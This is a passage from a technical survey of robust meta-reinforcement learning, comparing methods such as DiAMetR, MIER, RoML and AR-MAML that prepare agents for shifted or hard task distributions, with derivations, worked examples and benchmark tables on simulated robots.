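A second set of tests used training distributions in which far targets or strong winds were rare but possible. For the Ant, about 8% of the training goals lay beyond 0.5, and fewer than 1% (about two of the 200 training tasks) lay in the outermost test band.

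The baselines were RL², VariBAD and HyperX, which adds curiosity-driven exploration to meta-training. DiAMetR matched or beat all three on every test distribution, over four seeds. Returns fell for all the methods as the shift grew, but DiAMetR's fell more slowly, so its lead was largest under the largest shifts. The paper only plots these returns, so the gains are hard to quantify.

To make the comparison fair, Ajay and colleagues gave each baseline 250 meta-episodes of fine-tuning on the test distribution, which hardly changed its performance. The fine-tuning amounted to 10 training iterations, compared with 1,500 in the original meta-training, so the small effect isn't surprising. The results therefore mostly compare an agent that had practised on a wider range of tasks with agents that had not. The paper's ablations do not include a policy trained on random samples from a widened Gaussian,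 so they can't show how much of the benefit came from the adversary and how much from wider practice.

There is better evidence for keeping several policies. Ajay and colleagues compared the full method, which chooses a policy at test time, with always using the policy for a middle value of $\epsilon$ and always using the one for the largest. The full method did better than either, and the policy for the largest $\epsilon$ did poorly when the shift was small, as expected from the trade-off. But on a version of the Ant task where the reward grows steadily as the robot nears the goal, the full method only matched the middle policy, and its lead over the baselines was smaller. This reward guides the robot towards the goal, so the robot hardly has to search and gains little from knowing where goals usually are. The trade-off probably matters most when rewards are rare.

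With no task shift, DiAMetR matched or beat the baselines. Its set includes the ordinary $\epsilon = 0$ policy, so it should lose little return once the bandit has settled on a policy. It loses more during the 250 meta-episodes before that, when the agent also tries policies that search too widely.

A variant of the method gives each policy its own band of tasks, so that the policy for distant goals doesn't also have to search near ones. When each test distribution was a single ring of distances around the point robot, this variant kept a success rate of about 1 at every distance and beat the standard version. When the test distributions were whole discs that included the training area, it did no better than RL². The better design therefore depends on whether the shift replaces the old tasks or adds new ones to them, which the trainer may not know.

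### The cost of nine policies

The experiments used nine values of $\epsilon$, from 0 to 0.8 for tasks outside the training range and from 0 to 0.4 for tasks within it. Each Ant policy trained for 15.2 million steps, so a full set took about 137 million, nine times as many as one RL² policy. The policies train in parallel, and Ajay and colleagues say the main extra requirement is memory.

The adversary also needs data, and the published settings give it 300 trajectories per iteration, compared with 25 meta-episodes for the meta-policy. If each trajectory is a fresh 200-step episode, the adversary uses another 90 million steps for every robust Ant policy, far more than the meta-policy uses.

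More policies would allow a closer match to the actual shift, but the bandit would take longer to choose among them. However, one trained set of policies can serve many test distributions without retraining.

### Adapting a model instead of preparing policies (MIER)

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) introduces MIER, which deals with unfamiliar tasks only at test time. MIER trains a model of rewards and dynamics that adapts to a task by gradient descent on a context vector, which the policy also receives as an input. If the task is unfamiliar, the policy may not act well on the new vector, so MIER takes transitions stored from the training tasks, uses the adapted model to replace their rewards (and their next states, if the dynamics differ), and trains the policy further on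 the result. It doesn't search for hard tasks, although Ajay and colleagues group it with AdMRL as a method that trains against adversarially chosen tasks. MIER needs only 200 or 400 transitions from the new task, compared with DiAMetR's 100,000 steps on the Ant, but it has to retrain the policy for each unfamiliar task. It also depends on those few transitions being informative. A robot that hasn't yet found a hidden goal has seen no reward, so its model has little to learn from, and DiAMetR is designed for this case.

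In MIER's hardest velocity test, a simulated cheetah trained on target speeds of 0 to 1.5 metres per second and then had to run at 2.5 to 3. MIER did better than MAML and PEARL on this test and on one where a simulated Ant had to walk in directions missing from training. Mendonca and colleagues also ran tests that reversed the controls of some joints, always including one that had never been reversed in training. On the Ant version, MIER without relabelling did about as well as PEARL, and MIER with relabelling did better. The results, shown as plots, are averages over three seeds. Performance still declined as tasks moved further from the training range.

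*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) likens MIER's procedure to continuing to train by gradient descent on the new task, and considers such training a strong baseline for unfamiliar tasks. A robust meta-policy should therefore have to beat both continued training and an agent that has stopped learning. DiAMetR's comparison with fine-tuned baselines was a short test of this kind.

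Lee and Chung object that methods like MIER need additional training on experience from the test task. Their method, LDM, prepares in advance, as DiAMetR does, but mixes the latent vectors of training tasks at random instead of searching for hard combinations. For example, mixing "go north" with "go east" may produce "go north-east". A setting controls whether the mixtures can go beyond the training tasks, and staying between them worked best in most of their experiments.

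Imagined tasks help only if they resemble real ones. In *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found that tasks generated by earlier methods such as LDM often fail to capture what distinguishes one task from another. In tests on an Ant with goals in different directions, the encoder often mapped a generated task's data to a vector quite different from the one used to generate it. They added a training loss that penalises this mismatch, which aligned the vectors for unfamiliar tasks better with the true directions. DiAMetR's loss of performance with a plain autoencoder suggests the same weakness. An adversary can search only the tasks its decoder can represent, so a worst case over imagined tasks may leave out the ones the agent will meet.

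## Over-sampling the hardest fraction of tasks (RoML, 2023)

DiAMetR chooses its robustness level at test time, but needs nine policies and a trial period to do so. Greenberg and colleagues train a single policy to maximise CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, so the designer must choose $\alpha$ before training.

TR-MAML and AdMRL optimise for the single worst task, so improving return on the second-worst task doesn't improve their objectives. CVaR averages return over the tail of hardest tasks, so every task in it affects the objective, and a rare hopeless task makes up only a small part of the tail.

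Greenberg and colleagues propose two algorithms for this objective. CVaR-ML samples tasks as usual but trains only on those with the lowest returns. RoML (robust meta reinforcement learning) samples hard tasks more often. Both can run on top of an existing method such as VariBAD or PEARL without changing its update rule.

### Why a critic biases the CVaR gradient in ordinary reinforcement learning

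Most current policy-gradient methods use a critic, a network that predicts the return still to come from each state. The update makes an action more or less likely in proportion to $R - b$, where $R$ is the return and the baseline $b$ is the critic's prediction. Subtracting $b$ reduces noise. When the objective is the mean return, it does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all rollouts add up to one, so the effect of any constant cancels.

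This cancellation fails for CVaR in ordinary reinforcement learning. There is only one task there, so the tail consists of the worst rollouts. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient for that case:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - q_\alpha)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{rollout}) \,\big|\, R \le q_\alpha\big],$$

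where $P_\theta$ is the probability of the rollout under the policy and $q_\alpha$ is the return below which a fraction $\alpha$ of rollouts falls. The baseline has to be $q_\alpha$. Tamar and colleagues showed that without it the estimate does not approach the true gradient however many rollouts the trainer collects, and they constructed a case where the error can be arbitrarily large.

The estimated gradient can have the wrong sign, as a made-up example shows. A robot takes a short path with probability $p = 0.5$ and a long path otherwise. The long path always returns 6. The short path returns anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability, depending on the weather. The worst 10% of rollouts are the short-path ones with a return below 2, and their average return is 1. Raising $p$ would make very low returns more common and lower the average of the worst 10%. The correct gradient of that average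 with respect to $p$ is −2. Every rollout in the tail took the short path, so an estimate with baseline $b$ is $2(1-b)$, which is positive when $b < 1$.

Now suppose the weather is a hidden task. The worst 10% of tasks are those where the short path returns between 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average. The robot takes both paths in this weather, so its expected return is $0.5p + 6(1-p)$, and the correct gradient is −5.5. The estimate is $(0.5 - b) - (6 - b)$, which is also −5.5 because $b$ cancels.

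| Baseline | Estimated gradient, worst 10% of rollouts | Estimated gradient, worst 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −5.5 |
| 2 (the quantile of the rollouts) | −2 | −5.5 |
| 5.5 (the average return) | −9 | −5.5 |

With a baseline of 0, the estimate for rollouts has the right size but the wrong sign. All the rollouts in the tail took the short path and earned returns slightly above 0, so the update would make the robot more likely to take that path. A critic can cause the same error in any state where its prediction is lower than the return that follows. Researchers in ordinary reinforcement learning have therefore either used a simple policy gradient without a critic or accepted the bias.

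### The proof for meta-reinforcement learning

The proof uses the fact that a policy can change how likely a rollout is but not how likely a task is. For example, if tasks differ in their weather, a robot's choice of path doesn't affect which weather it gets.

Let $D(z)$ be the probability density of task $z$, $P_z^\theta(x)$ the density of return $x$ in that task, and $V_z(\theta)$ the expected return there. The tail $\Omega_\alpha$ is the set of tasks whose expected return is at most the quantile $q_\alpha$, which is now a quantile over tasks. The objective is

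$$J_\alpha(\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{\Omega_\alpha} D(z)\,V_z(\theta)\,dz.$$

A small change in the policy alters the returns of tasks in the tail and moves tasks across the tail's boundary. Greenberg and colleagues show that this movement has no effect on $J_\alpha$.

1. The tail always contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the task probability, so $\int_{\Omega_\alpha} D(z)\,dz = \alpha$ for every policy, and the derivative of this integral is zero. Since $D$ does not depend on $\theta$, any task probability that enters the tail must equal the probability that leaves it.
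2. Every task on the boundary has an expected return of exactly $q_\alpha$. The contribution of the moving boundary to the gradient is therefore $q_\alpha$ times the net probability that crosses it, which is zero.
3. Only the change inside the tail remains, namely $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{\Omega_\alpha} D(z)\,\nabla_\theta V_z(\theta)\,dz$.
4. Within one task, the probabilities of all returns add up to one, so $\int \nabla_\theta P_z^\theta(x)\,dx = 0$. Subtracting a baseline from every return changes nothing.

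The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{\Omega_\alpha} D(z)\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}(x-b)\,\nabla_\theta P_z^\theta(x)\,dx\,dz.$$

The first step of this argument fails in ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy changes the probability of the rollouts below the quantile, so the quantile has to move to compensate. This movement adds a term to the gradient that disappears only when the baseline equals $q_\alpha$.

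The theorem assumes that returns within each task have a continuous distribution, that expected return varies continuously from task to task, and that the baseline does not depend on $\theta$. The two-path example violates the first assumption, but adding a little random noise to each return would fix this without changing the numbers much.

A more important condition is that the trainer correctly identifies which tasks are in the tail. In practice it estimates each task's return from a few runs, and an unlucky run can put an easy task in the tail. In the weather example, with a single run per task, choosing the worst 10% of results would select the short-path runs with returns below 2, just as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the bias would come back. More runs per task reduce this problem.

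### CVaR-ML and the cost of discarding tasks

CVaR-ML follows the formula directly. It draws a batch of tasks from the original distribution and runs the agent one or more times in each, where a run covers all the episodes the agent gets for adapting to the task. It averages the results for each task, finds the $\alpha$-quantile of these averages, and passes only the tasks at or below it to the base algorithm's update. The update uses all the runs from these tasks, including the good ones.

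At $\alpha = 5\%$, the trainer learns from only 5 tasks in a batch of 100. Each of the other 95 needs as many rollouts, but the trainer uses them only to find the quantile.

The loss shows up as variance in the gradient. Let $m$ and $s^2$ be the mean and variance of a single task's gradient among tail tasks. A task drawn from the full distribution contributes its gradient divided by $\alpha$ if it lies in the tail, and zero otherwise, so the variance per task is

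$$\frac{s^2 + m^2}{\alpha} - m^2 \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{\alpha}.$$

If the trainer could draw tasks from the tail alone, the variance would be $s^2$. For a 5% tail, ordinary sampling therefore gives a variance at least 20 times larger. With $s^2 = 4$ and $m = 1$, for example, the variance is 99 with ordinary sampling and 4 with tail-only sampling. This comparison assumes that the trainer knows the quantile exactly.

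Ordinary risk-averse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Tamar and colleagues reduced it by sampling bad outcomes more often and correcting for the change, which made training on Tetris converge more than twice as fast when optimising for the worst 1% of outcomes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists sample inefficiency as a significant challenge for CVaR policy optimisation.

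Discarding good results can also prevent the agent from learning the solution. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In the paper's maze, a guard sometimes penalises an agent that takes the short path, while the long path is safe. During training with a standard CVaR method, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was among the worst 5%, so the update never used them. In most training steps, the worst 5% of episodes all had the same return, so the gradient was zero.

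CVaR-ML avoids this when it runs each task several times, because the update then includes the good runs from hard tasks. In the experiments, however, Greenberg and colleagues ran each task only once per batch.

### RoML line by line

RoML draws hard tasks in the first place. The trainer needs a family of task distributions $D_\phi$ with an adjustable parameter $\phi$, and one setting, $\phi_0$, must give the original distribution. Each iteration goes through these steps:

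1. Draw $N$ tasks, a share $\nu$ of them from the original distribution and the rest from the current $D_\phi$.
2. Run the agent once in each task and let the base algorithm make its usual update with all $N$ results.
3. Give each task from $D_\phi$ the importance weight $w_i = D_{\phi_0}(z_i)/D_\phi(z_i)$, and each task from the original distribution a weight of 1.
4. Compute $\hat q_\alpha$, the weighted $\alpha$-quantile of the returns, and $q_\beta$, the unweighted $\beta$-quantile.
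5. Select every task whose return is at most $q = \max(\hat q_\alpha, q_\beta)$.
6. Refit the sampler to the selected tasks:

$$\phi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\phi'} \sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} w_i \log D_{\phi'}(z_i).$$

The refit comes from the cross-entropy method, which statisticians developed for estimating the probability of rare events. The refit minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the tail of the original distribution to the sampler's distribution. For many standard families of distributions, the solution is a simple average. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) gives an example of a small network with random lengths, where the shortest route exceeds a limit about once in 75,000 draws. Estimating that probability to within about 3% took roughly 6,350 seconds with ordinary simulation and 3 seconds with the cross-entropy method.

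The importance weights correct for the over-sampling of hard tasks. A weight of 0.1 means the original distribution would produce such a task a tenth as often as the sampler does. Without the weights, the trainer would measure the tail of a batch already skewed towards hard tasks.

The two quantiles apply at different stages. At first the sampler matches the original distribution, and the worst 5% of a small batch may be a single task, which is too few to fit a distribution to. The larger fraction $\beta$, usually 20%, therefore determines the selection. Once most of the batch is hard, its worst 20% would lie far beyond the original 5% tail. Then $\hat q_\alpha$ is the higher of the two thresholds and keeps the sampler from moving to ever more extreme tasks.

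The hard tasks also change as the agent improves, so *The Cross Entropy Method*, Greenberg's 2022 software package, repeatedly re-estimates the quantile. The share $\nu$ of original tasks helps track these changes, because a sampler that stopped drawing tasks from a region could not detect that the agent had got worse there.

The policy update in step 2 is the base algorithm's normal update for average return, applied to a harder mix of tasks without weighting or discarding any data. By the theorem, this would be exactly the CVaR gradient if the sampler reproduced the tail perfectly. The trainer chooses the tasks before running them, so an unlucky run cannot affect whether its own task enters the update.

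### One sampler update by hand

Suppose each task is a rain intensity, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the agent's return is 10 minus twice the intensity. The sampler also uses an exponential distribution, currently with mean 2, so a task with intensity $z$ has weight $2e^{-z/2}$. The settings are $\alpha = 5\%$, $\beta = 20\%$ and $\nu = 20\%$, so two of the ten tasks come from the original distribution.

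| Rain intensity | Source | Return | Weight | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Sampler | −1.0 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 4.0 | Sampler | 2.0 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 3.0 | Sampler | 4.0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 2.2 | Sampler | 5.6 | 0.67 | No |
| 1.6 | Sampler | 6.8 | 0.90 | No |
| 1.2 | Original | 7.6 | 1.00 | No |
| 1.1 | Sampler | 7.8 | 1.15 | No |
| 0.7 | Sampler | 8.6 | 1.41 | No |
| 0.4 | Original | 9.2 | 1.00 | No |
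| 0.3 | Sampler | 9.4 | 1.72 | No |

The weights add up to 8.69, and 5% of that is 0.43. The two lowest returns have a combined weight of 0.40, just below 0.43, so the weighted 5% quantile is the third return, 4.0. The unweighted 20% quantile is the second return, 2.0. The higher of these two thresholds, 4.0, selects three tasks.

For exponential distributions, the new mean is the weighted average of the selected tasks:

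$$\frac{0.45 \times 3.0 + 0.27 \times 4.0 + 0.13 \times 5.5}{0.45 + 0.27 + 0.13} \approx 3.7.$$

In the original distribution, the worst 5% of tasks have intensities above 3.0, with a mean of 4.0, so this one update brings the sampler close to its target.

About 44% of the tasks that the new sampler draws belong to the original worst 5%. Even the best possible exponential distribution would reach only 47%, because it always produces some light rain. Drawing a fifth of the batch from the original distribution lowers the share for the whole batch to about 37%. That is seven times the share under ordinary sampling, but well short of the theoretical twentyfold gain. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also expected less than the full gain in practice. They clipped the weights to between 1/5 and 5 because errors in the estimated quantile could otherwise produce extreme weights.

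### Two paths in Khazad Dum

Greenberg and colleagues first tested both algorithms, built on VariBAD, on a map called Khazad Dum. The agent starts at a random point in the lower left and has to reach a target quickly. A short path crosses a bridge over an abyss, and a longer path avoids the bridge. Each task has its own rain intensity, which the agent cannot see directly. Rain makes the agent's steps on the bridge erratic and also reduces its score. If the agent falls into the abyss, it cannot reach the target and keeps losing points for every remaining step.

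The tail was the worst 1% of tasks. Each agent trained for 5 million frames and had four episodes of 32 steps per task. The results cover 30 seeds, with 3,000 test tasks per seed at the end of training.

VariBAD learned to try the short path and sometimes fell. The CVaR-ML and RoML agents took the longer path, which took more steps but gave a higher return on the worst 1% of tasks. RoML learned significantly faster than CVaR-ML, and its average return was competitive with VariBAD's.

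Once the agent preferred the longer path, rain no longer affected its return, and the sampler drifted back towards the original distribution. This is sensible, but the test provides little evidence about adaptation, because the longer path is safe in any weather and a robust agent does not need to find out how hard it is raining.

### Simulated robots

The larger tests used a simulated cheetah, humanoid and ant. Tasks differed in target speed, goal position, body mass (from half to double the normal value), or a combination of mass, head size and damping. Three more cheetah environments each varied ten randomly chosen physical properties. In HalfCheetah-Vel, Greenberg and colleagues extended the range of target speeds to 7 to strengthen the trade-off between easy and hard tasks.

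The tail here was the worst 5%, and the agent had two episodes of 200 steps per task. RoML and its base algorithm used the same settings, with no extra tuning, and had indistinguishable running times. The table gives returns over 1,000 test tasks, averaged over 30 seeds. Figures after ± are standard deviations, and the letters a to c mark the environments with ten properties.

| Environment | Worst 5%, base | Worst 5%, RoML | Mean, base | Mean, RoML |
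|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On VariBAD** | | | | |
| HalfCheetah-Vel | −202 ± 6 | −184 ± 4 | −82 | −95 |
| HalfCheetah-Mass | 1,072 ± 16 | 1,259 ± 19 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| HalfCheetah-Body | 835 ± 30 | 935 ± 17 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| HalfCheetah 10D a | 1,126 ± 6 | 1,227 ± 13 | 1,893 | 1,819 |
| HalfCheetah 10D b | 1,536 ± 39 | 1,697 ± 24 | 1,984 | 1,950 |
| HalfCheetah 10D c | 988 ± 13 | 999 ± 20 | 1,617 | 1,616 |
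| Humanoid-Vel | 801 ± 10 | 833 ± 4 | 880 | 883 |
| Humanoid-Mass | 1,283 ± 18 | 1,378 ± 20 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Humanoid-Body | 1,290 ± 19 | 1,365 ± 21 | 1,678 | 1,618 |
| Ant-Goal | −500 ± 9 | −454 ± 8 | −229 | −224 |
| Ant-Mass | 1,370 ± 6 | 1,385 ± 3 | 1,473 | 1,475 |
| Ant-Body | 1,365 ± 4 | 1,368 ± 4 | 1,476 | 1,472 |
| **On PEARL** | | | | |
| HalfCheetah-Vel | −1,156 ± 23 | −1,089 ± 31 | −534 | −519 |
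| HalfCheetah-Mass | 1,115 ± 19 | 1,186 ± 34 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
| HalfCheetah-Body | 800 ± 5 | 808 ± 6 | 1,655 | 1,437 |
| HalfCheetah 10D a | 1,140 ± 33 | 1,141 ± 27 | 1,843 | 1,783 |
| HalfCheetah 10D b | 1,623 ± 23 | 1,657 ± 18 | 1,866 | 1,859 |
| HalfCheetah 10D c | 1,016 ± 5 | 1,024 ± 6 | 1,425 | 1,399 |

RoML had the higher tail return in all 18 comparisons, but the gain varied greatly. It was 17% on HalfCheetah-Mass with VariBAD, 3 points of return on Ant-Body, and 1 point on the first ten-property environment with PEARL, which is far less than the spread between seeds. The Ant-Body difference may be real, since an average over 30 seeds is more precise than any one seed, but it is only 0.2% of the return.

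RoML's effect on average return depended on the base algorithm. With VariBAD, the mean rose slightly in four environments and fell in the other eight, by no more than 4% except on HalfCheetah-Vel. On HalfCheetah-Mass, both the mean and the return on the worst tasks improved, perhaps because practice on heavy robots also helped with lighter ones. With PEARL, the mean fell by 10% on HalfCheetah-Mass and by 13% on HalfCheetah-Body, where the agent gained 8 points on the worst 5% of tasks but lost 218 on average.

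The choice of base algorithm sometimes mattered more than whether RoML was added. In the third ten-property environment, plain PEARL had a higher tail return than VariBAD with RoML. On HalfCheetah-Vel, plain VariBAD did far better than PEARL with or without RoML.

Greenberg and colleagues found that the RoML humanoid coped with a heavy body by leaning forward so that gravity pulled it along. Where tasks had several parameters, the sampler mostly shifted the ones that affected the return. In a supplementary test on fitting sine curves, with RoML on top of MAML, the sampler strongly favoured large amplitudes and slightly favoured high frequencies. It did not shift the phase, which should hardly affect difficulty because it only moves the curve sideways. RoML had a lower error on the worst 5% of curves than MAML or CVaR-ML.

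### CVaR-ML, PAIRED, CeSoR and the naive sampler

The cheetah tests included three other methods. CeSoR, from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same kind of sampler to train an ordinary policy for CVaR. It starts by updating on the whole batch and gradually narrows the update to the tail. PAIRED chooses tasks by the regret between two agents. The table gives returns over the worst 5% of tasks, with mean returns in brackets.

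| Environment | CVaR-ML | PAIRED | CeSoR | VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Vel | −897 (−574) | −725 (−545) | −2,606 (−1,316) | −202 (−82) |
| HalfCheetah-Mass | 38 (113) | 438 (662) | 902 (1,398) | 1,072 (1,558) |
| HalfCheetah-Body | 76 (193) | 218 (492) | 478 (1,008) | 835 (1,616) |
| HalfCheetah 10D a | 120 (263) | 229 (551) | 637 (1,222) | 1,126 (1,893) |
| HalfCheetah 10D b | 141 (250) | 354 (706) | 981 (1,388) | 1,536 (1,984) |
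| HalfCheetah 10D c | 81 (192) | 81 (561) | 664 (1,274) | 988 (1,617) |

CVaR-ML failed on all six, on average as well as in the tail, and training for many more steps did not help. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the smaller effective batch may be the cause. Another cause could be that each task is judged by a single run. Early in training, the lowest results probably come from runs in which the cheetah fell or stalled, whatever its task, so the agent would rarely train on the runs in which it made progress. The unbiased-gradient theorem would not prevent this, because it assumes that the trainer has identified the tail correctly.

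CeSoR came closest to VariBAD on HalfCheetah-Mass, where one cautious way of running may work for many body masses. It did worst on HalfCheetah-Vel, where the agent has to infer the target speed.

PAIRED's low scores are weaker evidence against choosing tasks by regret. Greenberg and colleagues kept the settings from the original PAIRED paper, whose main tests were mazes, whereas RoML inherited settings that suited its base algorithm. PAIRED is also designed to reduce the largest regret, but the tests compared methods on their lowest returns.

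An ablation replaced RoML's sampler with a naive one. This sampler drew 100 tasks from the original distribution at the start of training, kept the 5 with the lowest returns, and then chose training tasks at random from only those 5.

| Return on the worst 5% of tasks | VariBAD | Naive sampler | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Body | 835 | 839 | 935 |
| HalfCheetah 10D a | 1,126 | 1,056 | 1,227 |
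| HalfCheetah 10D b | 1,536 | 1,340 | 1,697 |
| HalfCheetah 10D c | 988 | 978 | 999 |

The naive sampler did worse than VariBAD in all three ten-property environments. But it is a weak baseline, since it picks its tasks when the agent can hardly run and never revises the list. The results show that the trainer has to keep updating its choice of hard tasks and cover more than a handful of them, but they don't show that doing so requires the cross-entropy method. Prioritised level replay also updates its list continually and would have been a stronger comparison.

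### What the sampler requires

The trainer must be able to choose the training tasks, at least in part. This is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible elsewhere. For instance, the trainer of a self-driving car can pick the roads and hours, but a company that learns from its clients' cooling systems can't get harder systems on demand.

The trainer must also know the original task distribution, because the importance weights depend on each task's density. Unlike AdMRL, RoML does not need a formula for the reward, and it never reveals the task to the agent.

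The chosen family of distributions limits which tasks the sampler can favour. As Greenberg and colleagues point out, a family with a single peak can only over-sample hard tasks around one point. The distributions in their robot tests are more restrictive still. For each parameter, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they used

$$\mathrm{Beta}(2\phi,\; 2-2\phi),$$

which is uniform at $\phi = 0.5$ and has mean $\phi$. For any other value, the density rises steadily towards one end of the range. If very light and very heavy robots were equally hard, the refit would return a value near 0.5 and the sampler would stay close to uniform. If the heavy ones were somewhat harder, the sampler would lean towards them and show the agent fewer light ones, even though these were also in the tail. Separate distributions for each parameter also cannot capture hard combinations, such as a heavy body with low damping,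 without over-sampling each property on its own.

More flexible families would help, but they have more parameters to fit from a few selected tasks. Some task spaces also lack the structure that any such family needs. For example, if each task is to distinguish between a particular set of image classes, no natural scale places similar tasks close together, so the sampler can't use poor results on a few tasks to predict which others will be hard. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that a meaningful numerical representation of the tasks might solve this, but leave it to future work.

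### Later tests of RoML

*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) tested RoML on HalfCheetah-Body and HalfCheetah-Mass, using RoML's original configurations and PEARL as the base algorithm. The learning curves, over 10 runs, showed the same trade-off, with a lower average return but a better tail for RoML. The paper's own method, MPTS, predicts how hard tasks will be before the agent runs them. It kept the average return of ordinary sampling and did substantially better than RoML on the worst 5%. On HalfCheetah-Mass, its average return was about 10% higher than RoML's, consistent with the 10% RoML lost against plain PEARL in the original tests.

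*Fast and Robust* (2025) also compared methods built on PEARL in two of RoML's environments. Its method, PDTS, had a higher return on the worst 5% of tasks than RoML, MPTS and plain PEARL. Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method, and both use PEARL, the base algorithm with which RoML lost the most average return. VariBAD would be a harder test for the newer methods, since with it RoML's gains on the worst tasks were mostly larger and its losses in average return smaller.

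## Training a generator of hard tasks (AR-MAML, 2024)

RoML's sampler can only tilt each task parameter towards one end of its range, so it can't single out robots that are both heavy and lightly damped. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) uses a more flexible adversary, a neural network that reshapes the whole task distribution. Its method, AR-MAML, trains this network to generate tasks with a high loss after adaptation, while a MAML meta-learner trains on those tasks. The paper's motivation is that people often choose training distributions by hand or from simple priors, which can leave out important cases.

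### Reshaping a distribution with a flow

The generator is a normalising flow, an invertible function $g_\phi$ with trainable parameters $\phi$. It takes a task vector $u$ drawn from the original distribution $p_0$ and moves it to a new position, $\tau = g_\phi(u)$. Where the function squeezes many vectors into a small region, tasks become more common, and where it spreads them out they become rarer. The density of the new distribution is

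$$p_\phi(\tau) = p_0\big(g_\phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial g_\phi^{-1}(\tau)}{\partial \tau}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much the function squeezes or stretches space around $\tau$. A flow usually consists of several simple layers, and its determinant is the product of theirs.

Suppose a task's difficulty is a single number $u$ between 0 and 1, and the original distribution is uniform. The function $\tau = \sqrt{u}$ moves 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.64 to 0.8. The new density is $2\tau$, so the hardest tasks are twice as common as before and the easiest have almost disappeared. With several task parameters, a flow can also make a particular combination more common, such as a heavy body with low damping, without making all heavy bodies more common to the same extent.

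"Explicit" in the paper's title means that the trainer can compute the probability density of any task as well as draw samples. The trainer can therefore plot which tasks the generator favours and measure how far its distribution has moved from the original. The flow needs tasks that a vector of continuous numbers can describe, so PAIRED's mazes would not fit without some change to the generator.

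### The objective and its penalised form

Let $\ell_\tau(\theta)$ be the loss on task $\tau$ after the meta-learner has adapted from parameters $\theta$. In reinforcement learning, this is the negative of the return after adaptation. The constrained problem is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell_\tau(\theta)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p_0\,\|\,p_\phi) \le \delta,$$

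where $D$ measures the distance from the original distribution and $\delta$ is the largest distance allowed. The penalised form moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell_\tau(\theta)\big] - \lambda\, D(p_0\,\|\,p_\phi).$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the generator close to the original tasks, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the constraint. The allowed distributions form an uncertainty set like DiAMetR's, but AR-MAML trains one meta-learner for one setting of $\lambda$.

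If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty takes little compute. Apart from a constant, it equals $-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_0}[\log p_\phi(u)]$, so the trainer only has to draw task vectors from the original distribution and compute their density under the generator, without running the agent on them.

This divergence becomes infinite if the generator gives zero probability to any region of the original tasks. RoML's target distribution, which contains only the worst 5% of tasks, would therefore break the constraint for every finite $\delta$. The constraint does allow new tasks, however. Stretching a uniform distribution on 0 to 1 over the range 0 to 2 gives a divergence of only $\log 2$, about 0.69, although half of the resulting tasks lie outside the original range. If some of those are impossible, the designer has to exclude them by limiting the flow's output.

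### One round of updates

Each round alternates between the two players:

1. The generator produces a batch of tasks. The meta-learner adapts to each one, and MAML's outer update changes $\theta$ to lower the losses after adaptation.
2. The generator changes $\phi$ to make tasks with high losses more likely, minus the pull of the penalty.

AdMRL needed a differentiable reward formula for its version of the second step. AR-MAML uses the score-function gradient, the identity behind REINFORCE:

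$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell_\tau(\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\phi}\big[(\ell_\tau(\theta) - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

Here $b$ is any constant baseline. The formula uses only the value of the loss, so it doesn't need the loss's gradient with respect to the task's parameters. The simulator can therefore be a black box, and tasks can differ in dynamics as well as reward.

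To work through an update by hand, suppose the one-dimensional generator has a single parameter $k$, with $\tau = u^{1/k}$ and density $k\tau^{k-1}$. It starts at $k = 1$, where the distribution is uniform. Suppose also that the loss on each task equals its difficulty and that the baseline is the average loss, 0.5.

| Difficulty of the task | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss minus baseline | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
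| Change in log density per unit of $k$ | −0.61 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average product is 0.18, so the update raises $k$ and makes hard tasks more common. The exact gradient is 0.25. Sampling tasks with difficulties of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 instead would have given an estimate of 0.09, and difficulties of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 would have given 0.44. Score-function gradient estimates are noisy in this way, and in reinforcement learning the randomness of each task's return adds more noise. Larger batches reduce the noise, but each extra task requires more rollouts.

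### A constraint that is too loose or too tight

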